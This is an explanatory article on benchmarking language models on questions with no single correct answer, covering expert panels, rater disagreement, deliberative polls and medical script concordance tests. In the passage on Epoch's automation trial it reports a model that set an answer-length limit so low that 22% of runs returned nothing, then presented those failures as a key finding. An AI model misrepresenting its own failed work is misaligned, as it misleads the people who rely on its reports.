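# How to benchmark language models on ill-structured questions that have no single correct answer

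## Questions that have no answer key

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most benchmarks have an answer key. A mathematics benchmark pairs each problem with its correct result, a coding benchmark runs the model's program against a set of tests, and the score is the share of items the model gets right. But people also ask language models questions that no key could cover, such as whether a town should close its main street to cars, whether an argument about animal minds is any good, or how a hospital should divide its budget. Informed people answer these questions differently and can defend their answers. Benchmarks for such questions replace the key with something else, usually human judgement, and what a score means depends heavily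 on the replacement.

### Ill-structured and wicked problems

Suppose a pupil has to solve 3x + 5 = 20 for x. The pupil knows before starting that the answer will be a number, and knows which moves the rules of algebra allow. Anyone who doubts that the answer is 5 can check it by putting it back into the equation.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, proposed six characteristics of a "well structured" problem in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). First, there is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a machine could apply it. Second, the solver can represent the start, the goal and every state between them in a "problem space". Third, that space can also represent the moves from one state to the next. Fourth, it can represent whatever the solver learns along the way. Fifth, if solving the problem means acting on the physical world, the representation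 matches the laws of nature exactly. Sixth, all of this takes only a practical amount of computation and search.

A problem that lacks some of these marks is ill structured. Simon called this a residual concept, meaning one defined by what it is not. His main example was an architect designing a house. The client mentions a family size and a budget, and most of the other requirements only come up as the work proceeds. Nobody could list in advance all the materials and shapes the architect might consider. There is also no definite test of a finished design at the outset. This gap matters most for benchmarks, because an answer key and a program that matches answers to it are the kind of test the first mark requires.

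In the same year a professor of design and a professor of city planning at Berkeley described a similar difficulty in public policy. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, called solving an equation or finding checkmate in five moves a "tame" problem, and siting a freeway or changing a school curriculum a "wicked" one, in the sense of tricky rather than immoral. They gave wicked problems ten properties. Several of these bear directly on grading:

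- A wicked problem has no definitive formulation. Someone who traces poverty to poor schooling has already chosen a different remedy from someone who traces it to poor health.
- It has no stopping rule. Planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience.
- Its solutions are good or bad, or better or worse, and never true or false.
- There is no immediate and no ultimate test of a solution, since the consequences go on spreading for years.
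- Nobody can list all the possible solutions, or prove that the list is complete.

Two more properties are that planners cannot try out a solution, such as a freeway, and then undo it, and that they are liable for the consequences. The rest are that every wicked problem is essentially unique, that it can be considered a symptom of another problem, and that people can explain it in many ways, and the explanation they choose determines the remedy.

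The two accounts differ on how far ill-structured problems are from well-structured ones. Simon thought the difference was a matter of degree. An architect turns a vague commission into a series of small, well-structured jobs, such as choosing a heating system that will keep the house at 70 degrees through the coldest expected weather. Simon came close to saying that there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that somebody has formalized for a solver. Rittel and Webber thought planning problems were inherently different from scientific ones, and that it was morally objectionable for a planner to treat a wicked problem as a tame one. Each side seems right about its own subject. Simon was explaining how a solver arrives at a design, and his architect comes up with the tests along the way. A benchmark needs a test that other people will accept for the work of many solvers.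 It still faces the difficulty Rittel and Webber described, because many parties have an equal claim to judge a freeway and none has the power to decide what counts as correct.

For benchmarking, an ill-structured question can be defined as one whose goal, relevant considerations or test of success is not fixed in advance, so that several answers are defensible. This definition covers both accounts. Wicked problems are the ill-structured questions of public policy.

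### Four reasons for a missing key

Sometimes a question has an answer, or will have one, but nobody knows it yet. "Will shops on the main street take more money in the year after it closes to cars than in the year before?" is a forecast. Once the sales figures for both years are available, a grader can score the probability a model gave. If its terms are clear, such a question is not ill-structured.

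Experts may also weigh the same evidence differently. Rittel and Webber described a city that blames street crime on a shortage of police and hires more officers. Arrests then rise, but so do offences, slightly more slowly than national income. One analyst concludes that the policy failed. Another replies that crime would have risen further without the new officers, or that it is too soon to tell. Later data can test their views if they agree beforehand on a result that would count against one of them. Often they cannot agree on one, and they then disagree about the new data too.

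People with conflicting values, such as a shopkeeper and a parent of small children, could agree on every forecast about traffic, trade and air quality and still disagree about the street, because the shopkeeper cares more about access and the parent cares more about safety. No later event will show which of them was right. A grader can still check the facts each one relies on and whether each position is internally consistent.

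Lastly, a task may have many good results. Two speeches for the same occasion can both be excellent and have almost no sentences in common, so an answer key containing only one would mark the other wrong. This can happen even when everyone agrees that both are good. Later checks catch some failures. Simon noted that Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, which Wright almost certainly did not intend. But a dry roof does not show that the house was the best one possible, and nobody can see how a rejected town plan would have turned out.

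Real questions mix these cases. The street closure involves a forecast about trade, a dispute over how far other towns' experience applies, a conflict between access and safety, and a wide choice of possible layouts. Scoring the answers properly requires telling these parts apart. A benchmark that treats a forecast as a matter of taste gives credit to predictions that turn out wrong, and it scores the majority's opinion as the correct answer if it treats a conflict of values as a matter of fact.

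### The parts of a benchmark

Every benchmark has five parts. The items are the questions or tasks. The way of asking covers the wording, the form of the reply (a number, a choice among options, or an essay), and how many times the model answers. The standard is what the builders compare the answers with, and the scoring rule turns that comparison into a number. The human comparison shows how well people do on the same items under the same scoring rule.

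All of this is nearly automatic for 3x + 5 = 20, where a program only has to look for a 5. For an ill-structured question, each part is a decision that can change the result. Rittel and Webber made a related point about planners' mathematical optimization models. They wrote that fixing the range of solutions and constructing the measure of performance was the wicked part of the job, and very likely more essential than the search for the best solution that followed.

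Comparisons with humans also need more care than usual, because a perfect score may be out of reach. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models rate philosophical and other hard-to-verify arguments and earn points for matching expert ratings. The paper estimates that a model with the best possible judgement would score roughly 85 out of 100, because the experts' ratings are noisy. Measuring models against 100 would therefore overstate how far they fall short.

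Benchmarks for ill-structured questions differ most in their standard. When it consists of human judgements in place of a key, it is a human standard. Researchers have five main substitutes for a key:

- An expert panel answers the items, and a model earns credit for agreeing with its members.
- A survey of a population supplies a response distribution, the share of people who choose each option, and researchers compare it with the model's answers.
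- A group of people deliberates, exchanging reasons and perhaps changing their minds, and the standard comes from their survey answers before and after, as when Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, compared groups of models with citizens' assemblies on the Deliberative Reason Index, a measure of how consistently a group's views on an issue fit its policy preferences.
- Raters judge the reasoning and leave the verdict aside, usually with a rubric, a written list of criteria, as Cooper and colleagues did for 1,461 arguments.
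- The model's own answers to related questions serve as a check on one another, so that a model which puts the chance of A below the chance of "A and B" has made a mistake whatever the truth about A.

### A street and two models

Suppose a town asks a hundred residents whether it should close the main street to cars, and researchers put the same question to two language models many times each. The figures for this invented example are percentages.

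| Answer | Residents | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 35 | 0 | 30 |
| Support | 25 | 100 | 30 |
| Neutral | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Oppose | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| Strongly oppose | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A council that wants a recommendation might prefer Model A, because all of its answers lean towards closing the street, as 60 residents do. But "support" is not the residents' most common answer, and someone who read all of Model A's replies would never learn that 30 people object. Model B's replies are distributed much like the residents' answers. However, most users ask a question only once, and a quarter of the people who asked Model B would be told that the street should stay open to cars.

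Either model can come out ahead, depending on the scoring rule. No scoring rule can show whether these hundred people were the right standard, or whether the town should have asked them before or after they talked it over with the shopkeepers and the bus company.

### Whether skill on checkable tasks carries over

Such problems matter more if a model's results in mathematics and programming are a poor guide to how it handles everything else. There are reasons to suspect they are, including how developers now train models.

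Much of the recent progress in reasoning has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model answers a problem, a program scores each final answer 1 if it matches the known result and 0 otherwise, and training makes answers like the rewarded ones more likely. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, describe the method as inherently limited to domains where verifiers exist. The usual alternative is a reward model, a second model trained on human preferences to score whole replies. It works on any prompt but is less reliable than checking against a known result. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) adds that an open-ended reply can be valid in several ways while meeting only part of a request, so a single pass-or-fail mark discards information that would be useful for training.

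Flechtner, a political scientist in Zurich, sees no principled reason to expect skill at checkable tasks to bring skill at questions with no single correct answer. When several models work together on a checkable task, they often succeed by validating and improving one model's answer. A question such as how to reform healthcare has no ideal answer to converge on, and the quality of a decision depends on how well it takes account of different perspectives. Flechtner's argument is based on what the tasks demand, and it doesn't establish how much skill carries over in practice.

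In a controlled experiment, *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of one small model on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the source of the prompts and the kind of reward. It measured mathematics with competition problems and open-ended conversation with AlpacaEval, in which a model judge (a language model that rates answers) compares pairs of replies.

| Training | Mathematics (% correct) | Conversation (% of comparisons won) |
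|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics prompts, checked answers | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Training on chat raised mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics raised conversation scores less than half as much as training on chat did. Using more prompts with checkable answers did not close this gap. Another model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many of these prompts from many subjects, scored only 30.3 in conversation.

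Still, 29.9 is well above 4.3, so some improvement did carry over. But the models were far smaller than commercial ones. The reward model and the model judge may also rate the same kind of reply highly, which would inflate the chat-trained version's score. Everyday chat requests mostly have many good answers, so we can learn little from the experiment about conflicts of value.

Evidence from much stronger models supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its staff's work and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required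 judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under study. Some of the other shortfalls depend on Epoch's preferences, such as a chart that was too cluttered for its house style. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capabilities.

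Cooper and colleagues also hold that models are typically worse at tasks nobody can verify empirically or mathematically. Their index includes both kinds of task. One part has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory with correct answers, and Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right. On the two parts without an answer key, rating arguments and staying consistent, the best models were still well below the estimated ceilings in August 2026. The parts may differ in difficulty for other reasons, so the contrast is only suggestive.

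The same results show that models have kept improving on such questions, with scores on the combined index rising roughly in a straight line since late 2024. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 against a ceiling of about 91, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to saturate the argument-rating test within about a year. We can't determine from the scores alone how much of that rise is a by-product of training on checkable tasks and how much comes from other training.

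## Collecting the human judgements used as the standard

Benchmark builders who use human judgements as the standard must decide whom to ask, how many people to ask, and whether people should answer alone or after discussing the question. They must also decide whether to keep every answer or only a summary, such as the majority's choice.

### Whom to ask, and how many

Benchmark builders usually collect judgements from specialists, people paid to label items (often online), or a representative sample of a population. The right choice depends on why the question has no single correct answer. If people disagree because the evidence is hard to weigh, specialists are the obvious group to ask. A traffic engineer, for example, knows better than most residents how closing the main street would affect nearby roads. But the engineer has no special authority on how much access the town should give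 up for safety, so a sample of residents seems a better standard for that part.

Paid annotators are cheap and suit tasks that need only ordinary competence. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, asked online workers to pick the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. They collected up to 25 answers per sentence for less than half the cost of the conventional approach. But online workers are not a random sample of the public, so their split on a contested question may not match that of a town or country.

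How many people to ask depends on whether the builder wants only the majority's answer or the whole distribution of responses. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) use a formula for the error in a distribution estimated from m independent raters. The expected squared error, added up over the options, is (1 − p₁² − p₂² − …)/m, where p₁, p₂ and so on are the options' true shares. Five raters can identify an overwhelming majority, but they are too few to measure a split accurately. If a population is evenly split between two answers, five raters will typically miss each share by about 22 percentage points, and a hundred raters by about 5.

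More raters per item usually means fewer items. Li and colleagues cite a result that a builder with a large budget gets more from labelling more items than from adding raters per item, under certain assumptions about comparing two systems. This result doesn't help a builder who wants to know how opinion divides on each item.

Some builders also throw away the most contested items. In *Embracing Diversity*, Muscato, Bushipaka and colleagues (2025) used a dataset in which three annotators judged whether a web page supported or opposed a claim on a controversial topic. They wanted to train models on the full range of human answers, but they dropped every page on which no two annotators agreed so that they could compare their method with one that needs a majority label. Those pages might have been the most useful ones for a benchmark of ill-structured questions.

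### Disagreement as error

One way to handle disagreement is to assume that every item has a true answer and that raters sometimes get it wrong. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the standard method for medical records. If somebody knew each patient's true condition, they could count each doctor's errors. If they knew how often each doctor erred, and in which direction, they could work out the most probable condition of each patient. Nobody knows either, so the method estimates them in turn:

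1. Guess the true answer to every item, for example by taking the majority's.
2. Treat those guesses as the truth. Estimate how common each true answer is, and how often each rater gives each possible reply when a particular answer is true.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer to every item.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

The result can differ from the majority vote. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, 80% of items belong to category 2 and the rest to category 1. Two raters put an item in category 1, and the third puts it in category 2.

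| Rater | Reply | Chance of this reply if the truth is 1 | Chance of this reply if the truth is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Second | 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Third | 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Multiplying the frequency of category 1 by the chances in its column gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. The same calculation for category 2 gives 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The probability that the majority is right is the first product divided by the sum of the two, or about 0.11. The first two raters often say 1 when the truth is 2, while the third rarely says 2 when the truth is 1.

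There is a good case for treating disagreement as error, because people misread questions and click on the wrong option. If raters err independently and each is right more often than not, a large enough majority is almost certain to be right. Agreement alone is a poor test of quality, because two raters who make the same mistake also agree. The method accounts for each rater's habits, so it gives no weight to someone who answers without regard to the item, and it can get as much information from a rater who is always wrong on yes-or-no items as from one who is always right.

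Passonneau and Carpenter also applied the method to word senses. It gave high-confidence labels for most of the sentences, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. Anyone who took the trained annotators' disagreement as a sign of ambiguity would probably have overestimated how ambiguous the sentences were.

The method assumes that each item has exactly one true answer, so a high confidence score is not evidence that one exists. It also requires most raters to be roughly reliable, and cannot be used to separate correct answers from false ones if too many raters deliberately answer wrongly. Suppose a town used it on fifty questions about streets and parking, and a third of the residents consistently put access before safety. The method would probably estimate high error rates for those residents and discount their answers, even though they had made no mistake.

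### Disagreement as information

The alternative is to keep the disagreement as part of the data. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) uses the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between raters, as opposed to slips of attention. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that only one view can hold. Everyone should give the same capital for Italy, but careful people can differ on whether a comment is toxic, or whether "I'm just mad at my agent" means yes or no as a reply to "Everything ok?"

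The best-known dataset of this kind is ChaosNLI, which Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) describe in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* It has 4,645 items with 100 answers each. Most of the items come from two older benchmarks, in which annotators read a short description and decide whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Nie and colleagues took only items from these benchmarks on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed.

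A three-to-two split among five raters was a poor predictor of how a hundred people would answer. One item describes a person gliding under a huge parachute at sunrise, and raters judged the statement that the person is "falling to safety". Three of the original five had called this correct, while the hundred new raters split 50 to 50 between "correct" and "neither". Another item describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones. Three of the original five had accepted that she was listening to music, but 93 of the new hundred chose "neither". The majority answer changed on 25% of the contested items from one older benchmark and 32% of those from the other, which is only 4% and 5% of the full collections.

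Near-even splits could still be due to carelessness, and the usual check, whether raters agree with one another, doesn't help when the builder wants to measure disagreement. Nie and colleagues instead tested raters on items with an obvious answer, defined as those on which more than 95% of 50 earlier raters had agreed. New raters had to get five of these right and then pass a training round. After that, about one item in ten was a hidden check, and the system blocked anyone who fell below 75% on the checks or missed four in a row. About 40% of applicants failed the entry test for the two older benchmarks.

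They then gave 200 items from each part of the dataset to a hundred new people. The two groups' distributions were nearly the same, with an average distance of 0.04 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. An even spread of answers over the options was 0.30 to 0.38 away. The share of people giving minority answers ranged from almost nothing to half, depending on the item, and was about the same in the second group. If those answers had been random slips, the share should have been small and similar across items.

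This is strong evidence that the splits are a stable feature of the items, but weaker evidence that every answer is reasonable, because the same share of people can get a trick question wrong every time. The raters also typically spent only 10 to 13 seconds on an item, so the distributions reflect first impressions. Plank acknowledges that distinguishing errors from real variation is an unsolved problem.

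Disagreements about inferences can persist even after raters receive more context, according to earlier work cited in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, 2026). Kang and Mussmann treat the size of the majority as a guide to how much a wrong answer matters. If ten annotators split six to four on whether a comment is toxic, either label is defensible, but a model that contradicts all ten has clearly failed.

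Builders who keep every rater's answers don't have to choose between the two approaches when collecting the data. They or others can later run Dawid and Skene's method, take the majority answer, or use the full distribution, which can't be recovered from majority answers alone. Plank therefore asks builders to release the individual answers, where they can do so responsibly, along with details such as who gave each answer, how long it took and how sure the rater was.

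### When the majority contradicts itself

Even a benchmark builder who wants only the group's view may find that the group doesn't have a coherent one. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) uses an example from legal scholarship in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (P) and the defendant's conduct breached it (Q).

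| | Valid contract (P) | Breach (Q) | Liable (P and Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge is consistent, but the majority accepts P, accepts Q and rejects "P and Q". The defendant therefore goes free if the court votes directly on liability, but loses if it votes on the contract and the breach and then applies the law. A group can even reject a conclusion unanimously when a majority accepts each of its premises. List and Pettit also describe three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Two of the three think the danger is serious, two think the device would work, and two think they could bear the cost. No worker accepts all three points, so they all reject the purchase.

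A cleverer voting rule does not solve the problem. List and Pettit prove that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of views that individually rational people might hold.
- It gives each person the same weight.
- It decides every proposition in the same way, looking only at people's judgements on that proposition.
- It always produces a group view that is complete and consistent and includes whatever follows logically from it.

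The third condition is the most open to dispute, and courts can drop it by voting only on the premises. A group can also let one member decide, but then its members no longer have equal weight.

A benchmark answer key made up of majority answers can therefore be impossible for any consistent model to match. In the court example, a model that follows the law can agree with the majority on at most two of the three questions, so it would lose a point for being consistent. The benchmark's builder also influences the standard by choosing what to ask, because asking a panel only about the premises leads to the opposite verdict from asking it only about the conclusion.

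List and Pettit describe another way to get consistent group judgements. Suppose the members of a group can stand in a single line so that, for every proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. If the group has an odd number of members, the majority's view on each proposition is then the view of the person in the middle. That person's views are consistent, so the majority's are too. The members can still disagree about almost everything. Discussion might produce such an ordering, but List and Pettit leave open whether it does.

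### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s to find out what a population would think about an issue if it had the time and information to consider it properly. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run more than 150 of them. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) describe the procedure in *DeliberationBench*, which uses the results of past polls to assess how chatbots influence people's views. It runs as follows:

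1. The organizers survey a random, representative sample of citizens on a set of proposals.
2. They give the participants briefing materials, after vetting these for balance.
3. The participants discuss the proposals in small groups, with a set structure.
4. They put questions to experts who disagree with one another.
5. They answer the survey again.

The participants don't have to reach a joint decision. The second survey gives a distribution of responses, as an ordinary poll would, and comparing it with the first shows how the participants' answers changed.

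Hewitt and colleagues argue that such a poll makes a good standard because people can accept the procedure without agreeing on the answer. The shopkeeper and the parent will never agree about the main street, so neither would accept an answer key written by the other. But they might both accept the considered view of a fair sample of their neighbours who had heard both sides. Participants usually learn about the subject, so their answers to the second survey are better informed than their answers to the first. Those who change their minds do so mainly for reasons they accept.

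A fair procedure can still produce a mistaken answer. Hewitt and colleagues say a chatbot might sometimes move people in a better direction than a deliberative poll would, and advise against training models to match the polls. On questions of fact, later evidence should take precedence over the poll.

Most disagreement remains after the process. Across the US polls that Hewitt and colleagues used, the standard deviation of people's answers fell by about 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average gap between Democrats and Republicans fell by 0.31 points. The briefing, the experts and the discussion together produced these changes. Earlier work by Fishkin and colleagues suggests that views come closer on complicated policy questions, but not on symbolic issues tied to people's identities. That would make sense if the process mostly resolves disagreements caused by missing information.

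Averages and spreads can also miss many changes of opinion. If ten supporters of a proposal and ten opponents swap sides, neither figure changes. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links opinion change after deliberation to people selectively adopting well-reasoned arguments, and warns that standard measures of polarization may miss the resulting patterns. This is another reason to keep each person's answers from before and after the discussion.

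### Objections to using deliberative polls

Discussion may distort people's views instead of improving them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in work that includes a Yale Law Journal article (2000), drew attention to group polarization, the tendency of a group to move further towards the side it already favoured. The essay *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy* gives the example of jurors whose individual figures for a company's punitive damages average $1.5 million before they talk. Group polarization would lead them to settle on a higher award than that. If deliberative polls worked like this, the second survey would partly record which side happened to have more people in the room.

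Fishkin and three co-authors tested the objection on the polls themselves in *Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022). They looked for three effects: group members becoming more alike, the group's average moving towards the nearer extreme, and the average moving towards the views of men or of richer or better-educated members. They reasoned that all three should appear if people seek approval and avoid conflict, but that there is no general reason to expect any of them if people weigh the arguments. In 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue, from 21 polls, they found that none of the three effects was strong or routine.

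This is a good reply for deliberative polls, which mix people with different views, give them balanced materials and don't ask for a verdict. It doesn't apply to a benchmark builder who asks five like-minded experts on a call to agree on a rating. It also can't show that the participants ended up with better views, because Luskin and colleagues define the ideal as the views people would hold with unlimited information and thought, which nobody can observe.

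The sample is another weak point, because people who spend a weekend discussing energy policy may differ from those who decline. Organizers who survey both groups beforehand can compare their opinions and backgrounds, but not how willing they are to change their minds. The national polls in *DeliberationBench* had between 393 and 962 US participants, which is enough to estimate national averages but not opinion in other countries. Hewitt and colleagues add that the idea of deliberation as a neutral standard comes from Western liberal democracy, and that people from other traditions may not accept it.

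The briefing materials are harder to defend. Someone has to choose which facts and arguments to include, and Hewitt and colleagues concede that experts cannot do this from a "view from nowhere". Vetting by opposing sides and open questioning of rival experts reduce the risk of a one-sided briefing. But the organizers still decide which sides count as opposing, and a proposal that none of those sides favours may never come up. Materials also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out questions on immigration because relevant facts had changed in the few years since the last poll, and they expect to need new polls for many of the questions they kept.

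## Scoring answers against an expert panel or a population

People usually give a range of answers to an ill-structured question, so a benchmark needs a rule for scoring a model against that range. One kind of rule scores each possible answer according to how many people chose it. Another measures how far the model's distribution of answers is from the human distribution.

### Panel credit

The best-known rule for scoring answers against an expert panel comes from medical education. Doctors often have to act before they have all the facts, and experienced doctors can disagree about what a new fact means. The script concordance test examines only how they interpret new facts. "Script" is a term from psychology for the organized knowledge of an illness that a doctor recalls when seeing a patient.

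*Validation of undergraduate medical student script concordance test (SCT) scores* (Goos, Schubach et al., 2016) describes a test for surgical students in Freiburg. In one case, a visibly ill 25-year-old woman arrives at the emergency room with nausea and excruciating pain in her lower right abdomen, but she has not vomited. The student considers an ectopic pregnancy, then learns that the pain started suddenly two hours ago. The student rates how this new fact affects the hypothesis on a scale from −2 ("very unlikely") to +2 ("very likely"), where 0 means it makes no difference.

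The test has no answer key. A panel of experienced doctors takes it too, each member alone, and an answer then earns panel credit:

credit = number of panel members who chose the answer ÷ number who chose the most popular answer

*Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) gives an example with 18 panel members. Fifteen choose −2, two choose −1 and one chooses 0. An examinee earns 15/15, or 1, for answering −2; 2/15, or 0.13, for −1; and 1/15, or 0.07, for 0. Nobody on the panel chose +1 or +2, so those answers earn nothing. The score for the whole test is the average credit, multiplied by 100.

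Some disagreement among the panel is useful here, whereas examiners discard ordinary multiple-choice questions on which experts disagree. Fournier and colleagues report that questions on which the panel varies separate experienced examinees from inexperienced ones better than questions on which it is unanimous, although very wide disagreement only adds noise. They recommend at least 15 panel members for important exams and say that going beyond 20 improves reliability only slightly. The panel should consist of doctors with broad experience in the field, because the test compares trainees with the profession they want to join.

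Scores on such tests rise with experience. In *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009) tested medical students, residents (qualified doctors training in a specialty) and specialists in Quebec on 70 questions about cancer treatment. The students averaged 51.6, the residents 71.2 and the specialists 76.7. One student, who had spent two months on cancer wards, scored 74.9, far above the other students. The specialists' own answers made up the key, but they still scored well below 100 because nobody agrees with the majority on every question.

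This is reasonable evidence that the test measures something doctors learn on the job. But part of the rise comes from using specialists as the panel, since anyone who has worked alongside specialists will tend to answer as they do, whether or not the habits they share are good medicine.

### Language models on the script concordance test

Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues turned the test into a benchmark for language models. They assembled 750 questions from ten medical datasets across several countries, including nine datasets that had not been released before. They compared the models' results with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians, the senior doctors responsible for patients' care.

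Their 2025 preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, covers four models. GPT-4o scored highest at 63.6%, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 58.8%, o1-preview at 58.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 54.4%. The order was surprising because o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI trained to work through many steps before answering, usually beat GPT-4o on medical exams.

The final paper appeared in NEJM AI later that year and covers ten models. According to PcMed Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary for clinicians, OpenAI's o3 scored highest with 67.8%. GPT-4o followed with 63.9%, while o1-preview scored 58.2%, DeepSeek R1 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. The models tuned for reasoning matched or beat the students on several component exams, but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

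The pattern of the models' mistakes may be more informative than their rank. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes it as systematic overconfidence, with the models choosing −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely. About 30% of the questions contained a red herring, a new fact that should have changed nothing. In *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, a report on the work in the student newspaper The Gateway, McCoy says the models were really bad at these questions. The newspaper reports that they treated the red herrings as significant 90% of the time.

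McCoy's university, the University of Alberta, went further in its announcement, *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025), which says some recent improvements in AI reasoning have made the overconfidence worse. The scores only partly support this. Three of the reasoning models did worse than GPT-4o, which answers without first working through a long series of steps, but the best model overall was also a reasoning model.

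All of these models are now old. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on 30 medical benchmarks that include the public questions. Their headline ranking combines the script concordance questions with tests of medical knowledge, calculation and reading, so readers can learn little from a model's rank about how it handles a red herring.

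*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a related benchmark, gives a clearer view of models from late 2025. Emergency physicians wrote its 194 cases based on real patients' notes. Each case starts with three to five possible diagnoses. Evidence then arrives in stages, as it would in a hospital, and at each stage the model rates how the new evidence affects a diagnosis, from −2 to +2. Two physicians rated every step independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The model is therefore scored against a single agreed rating, and panel credit does not apply.

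Mehandru and colleagues instead use weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two sets of ratings are identical and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. It penalizes larger disagreements more, so confusing +2 with −2 counts four times as much as confusing +2 with +1. GPT-5.2 scored 0.677, and the version that reasons at length before answering scored 0.676. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.662 without extended reasoning and 0.652 with it. o4-mini, a small reasoning model, scored highest at 0.691, but the differences among the top seven models were slight.

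Extended reasoning also had no consistent effect on how readily the models revised their judgments. It raised the number of ratings other than 0 from 418 to 737 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but for GPT-5.2 the number fell from 354 to 323. If reasoning makes models commit too early, as the results of McCoy and colleagues seemed to suggest, the effect depends on the model.

These models are hard to compare with doctors because their scores are weighted kappas, while the agreement between the two physicians is reported as the percentage of identical ratings, which was only 52.6%. The models did much better when they also saw a physician's explanation of why the new evidence mattered, with GPT-5.2 rising from 0.677 to 0.795. Mehandru and colleagues read this as a sign that the models have the medical knowledge but struggle to apply it, though they concede that an explanation may simply point the model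 to the diagnosis that matters.

### Objections to panel credit

Some specialists in medical education doubt that panel credit measures reasoning. Lineberry and colleagues argued in 2013 that the scoring can credit contradictory answers, and that examinees can raise their scores by avoiding the ends of the scale.

As an example of the first problem, suppose seven members of a panel say that sudden pain makes an ectopic pregnancy more likely (+1), six say less likely (−1), and two say it makes no difference (0). The credits are 1 for "more likely", 0.86 for "less likely" and 0.29 for "no difference". Two examinees who contradict each other both score well, while one who chooses the answer between theirs scores badly. Yet hospital records could settle the question, and at least one of the two popular answers is wrong.

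The usual defence is that experienced doctors really do disagree, and that exam scoring should reflect this. This defence works better for questions about treatment, which script concordance tests also include. Fournier and colleagues note that more than one option may be justifiable in these cases. One doctor might order a scan for an elderly patient because it could confirm a dangerous clot, while another might hold back because the dye could damage the patient's kidneys. Both answers can deserve credit, because the doctors may agree on all the facts and still weigh the risks differently. The objection seems right for purely diagnostic questions. Test builders can reduce the problem by dropping questions on which the panel is widely split, as Fournier and colleagues had already advised.

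The second problem comes from how builders choose questions. When most of a panel answers −2 or +2, the case is usually clear-cut and does little to separate good examinees from weak ones, so builders have a reason to keep few such questions. In the remaining questions, the panel's most common answer will often be −1 or +1, and even when it isn't, some members will probably have chosen the milder rating. An examinee who can tell only the direction of an effect should therefore give the mild answer every time.

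Fournier and colleagues saw this danger and told test builders to spread the panel's answers over the whole scale, because "test-wise students" would soon notice if most answers were at −1 and +1. Cautious answering gains much less when builders follow this advice; otherwise, a low score may partly reflect how someone uses the scale.

The language models tended to choose the extremes, so some of the gap between them and the doctors could be a penalty for strong wording rather than poor judgement. Their errors on the red herrings are harder to explain this way, because any answer other than 0 is wrong on those items, even −1 or +1.

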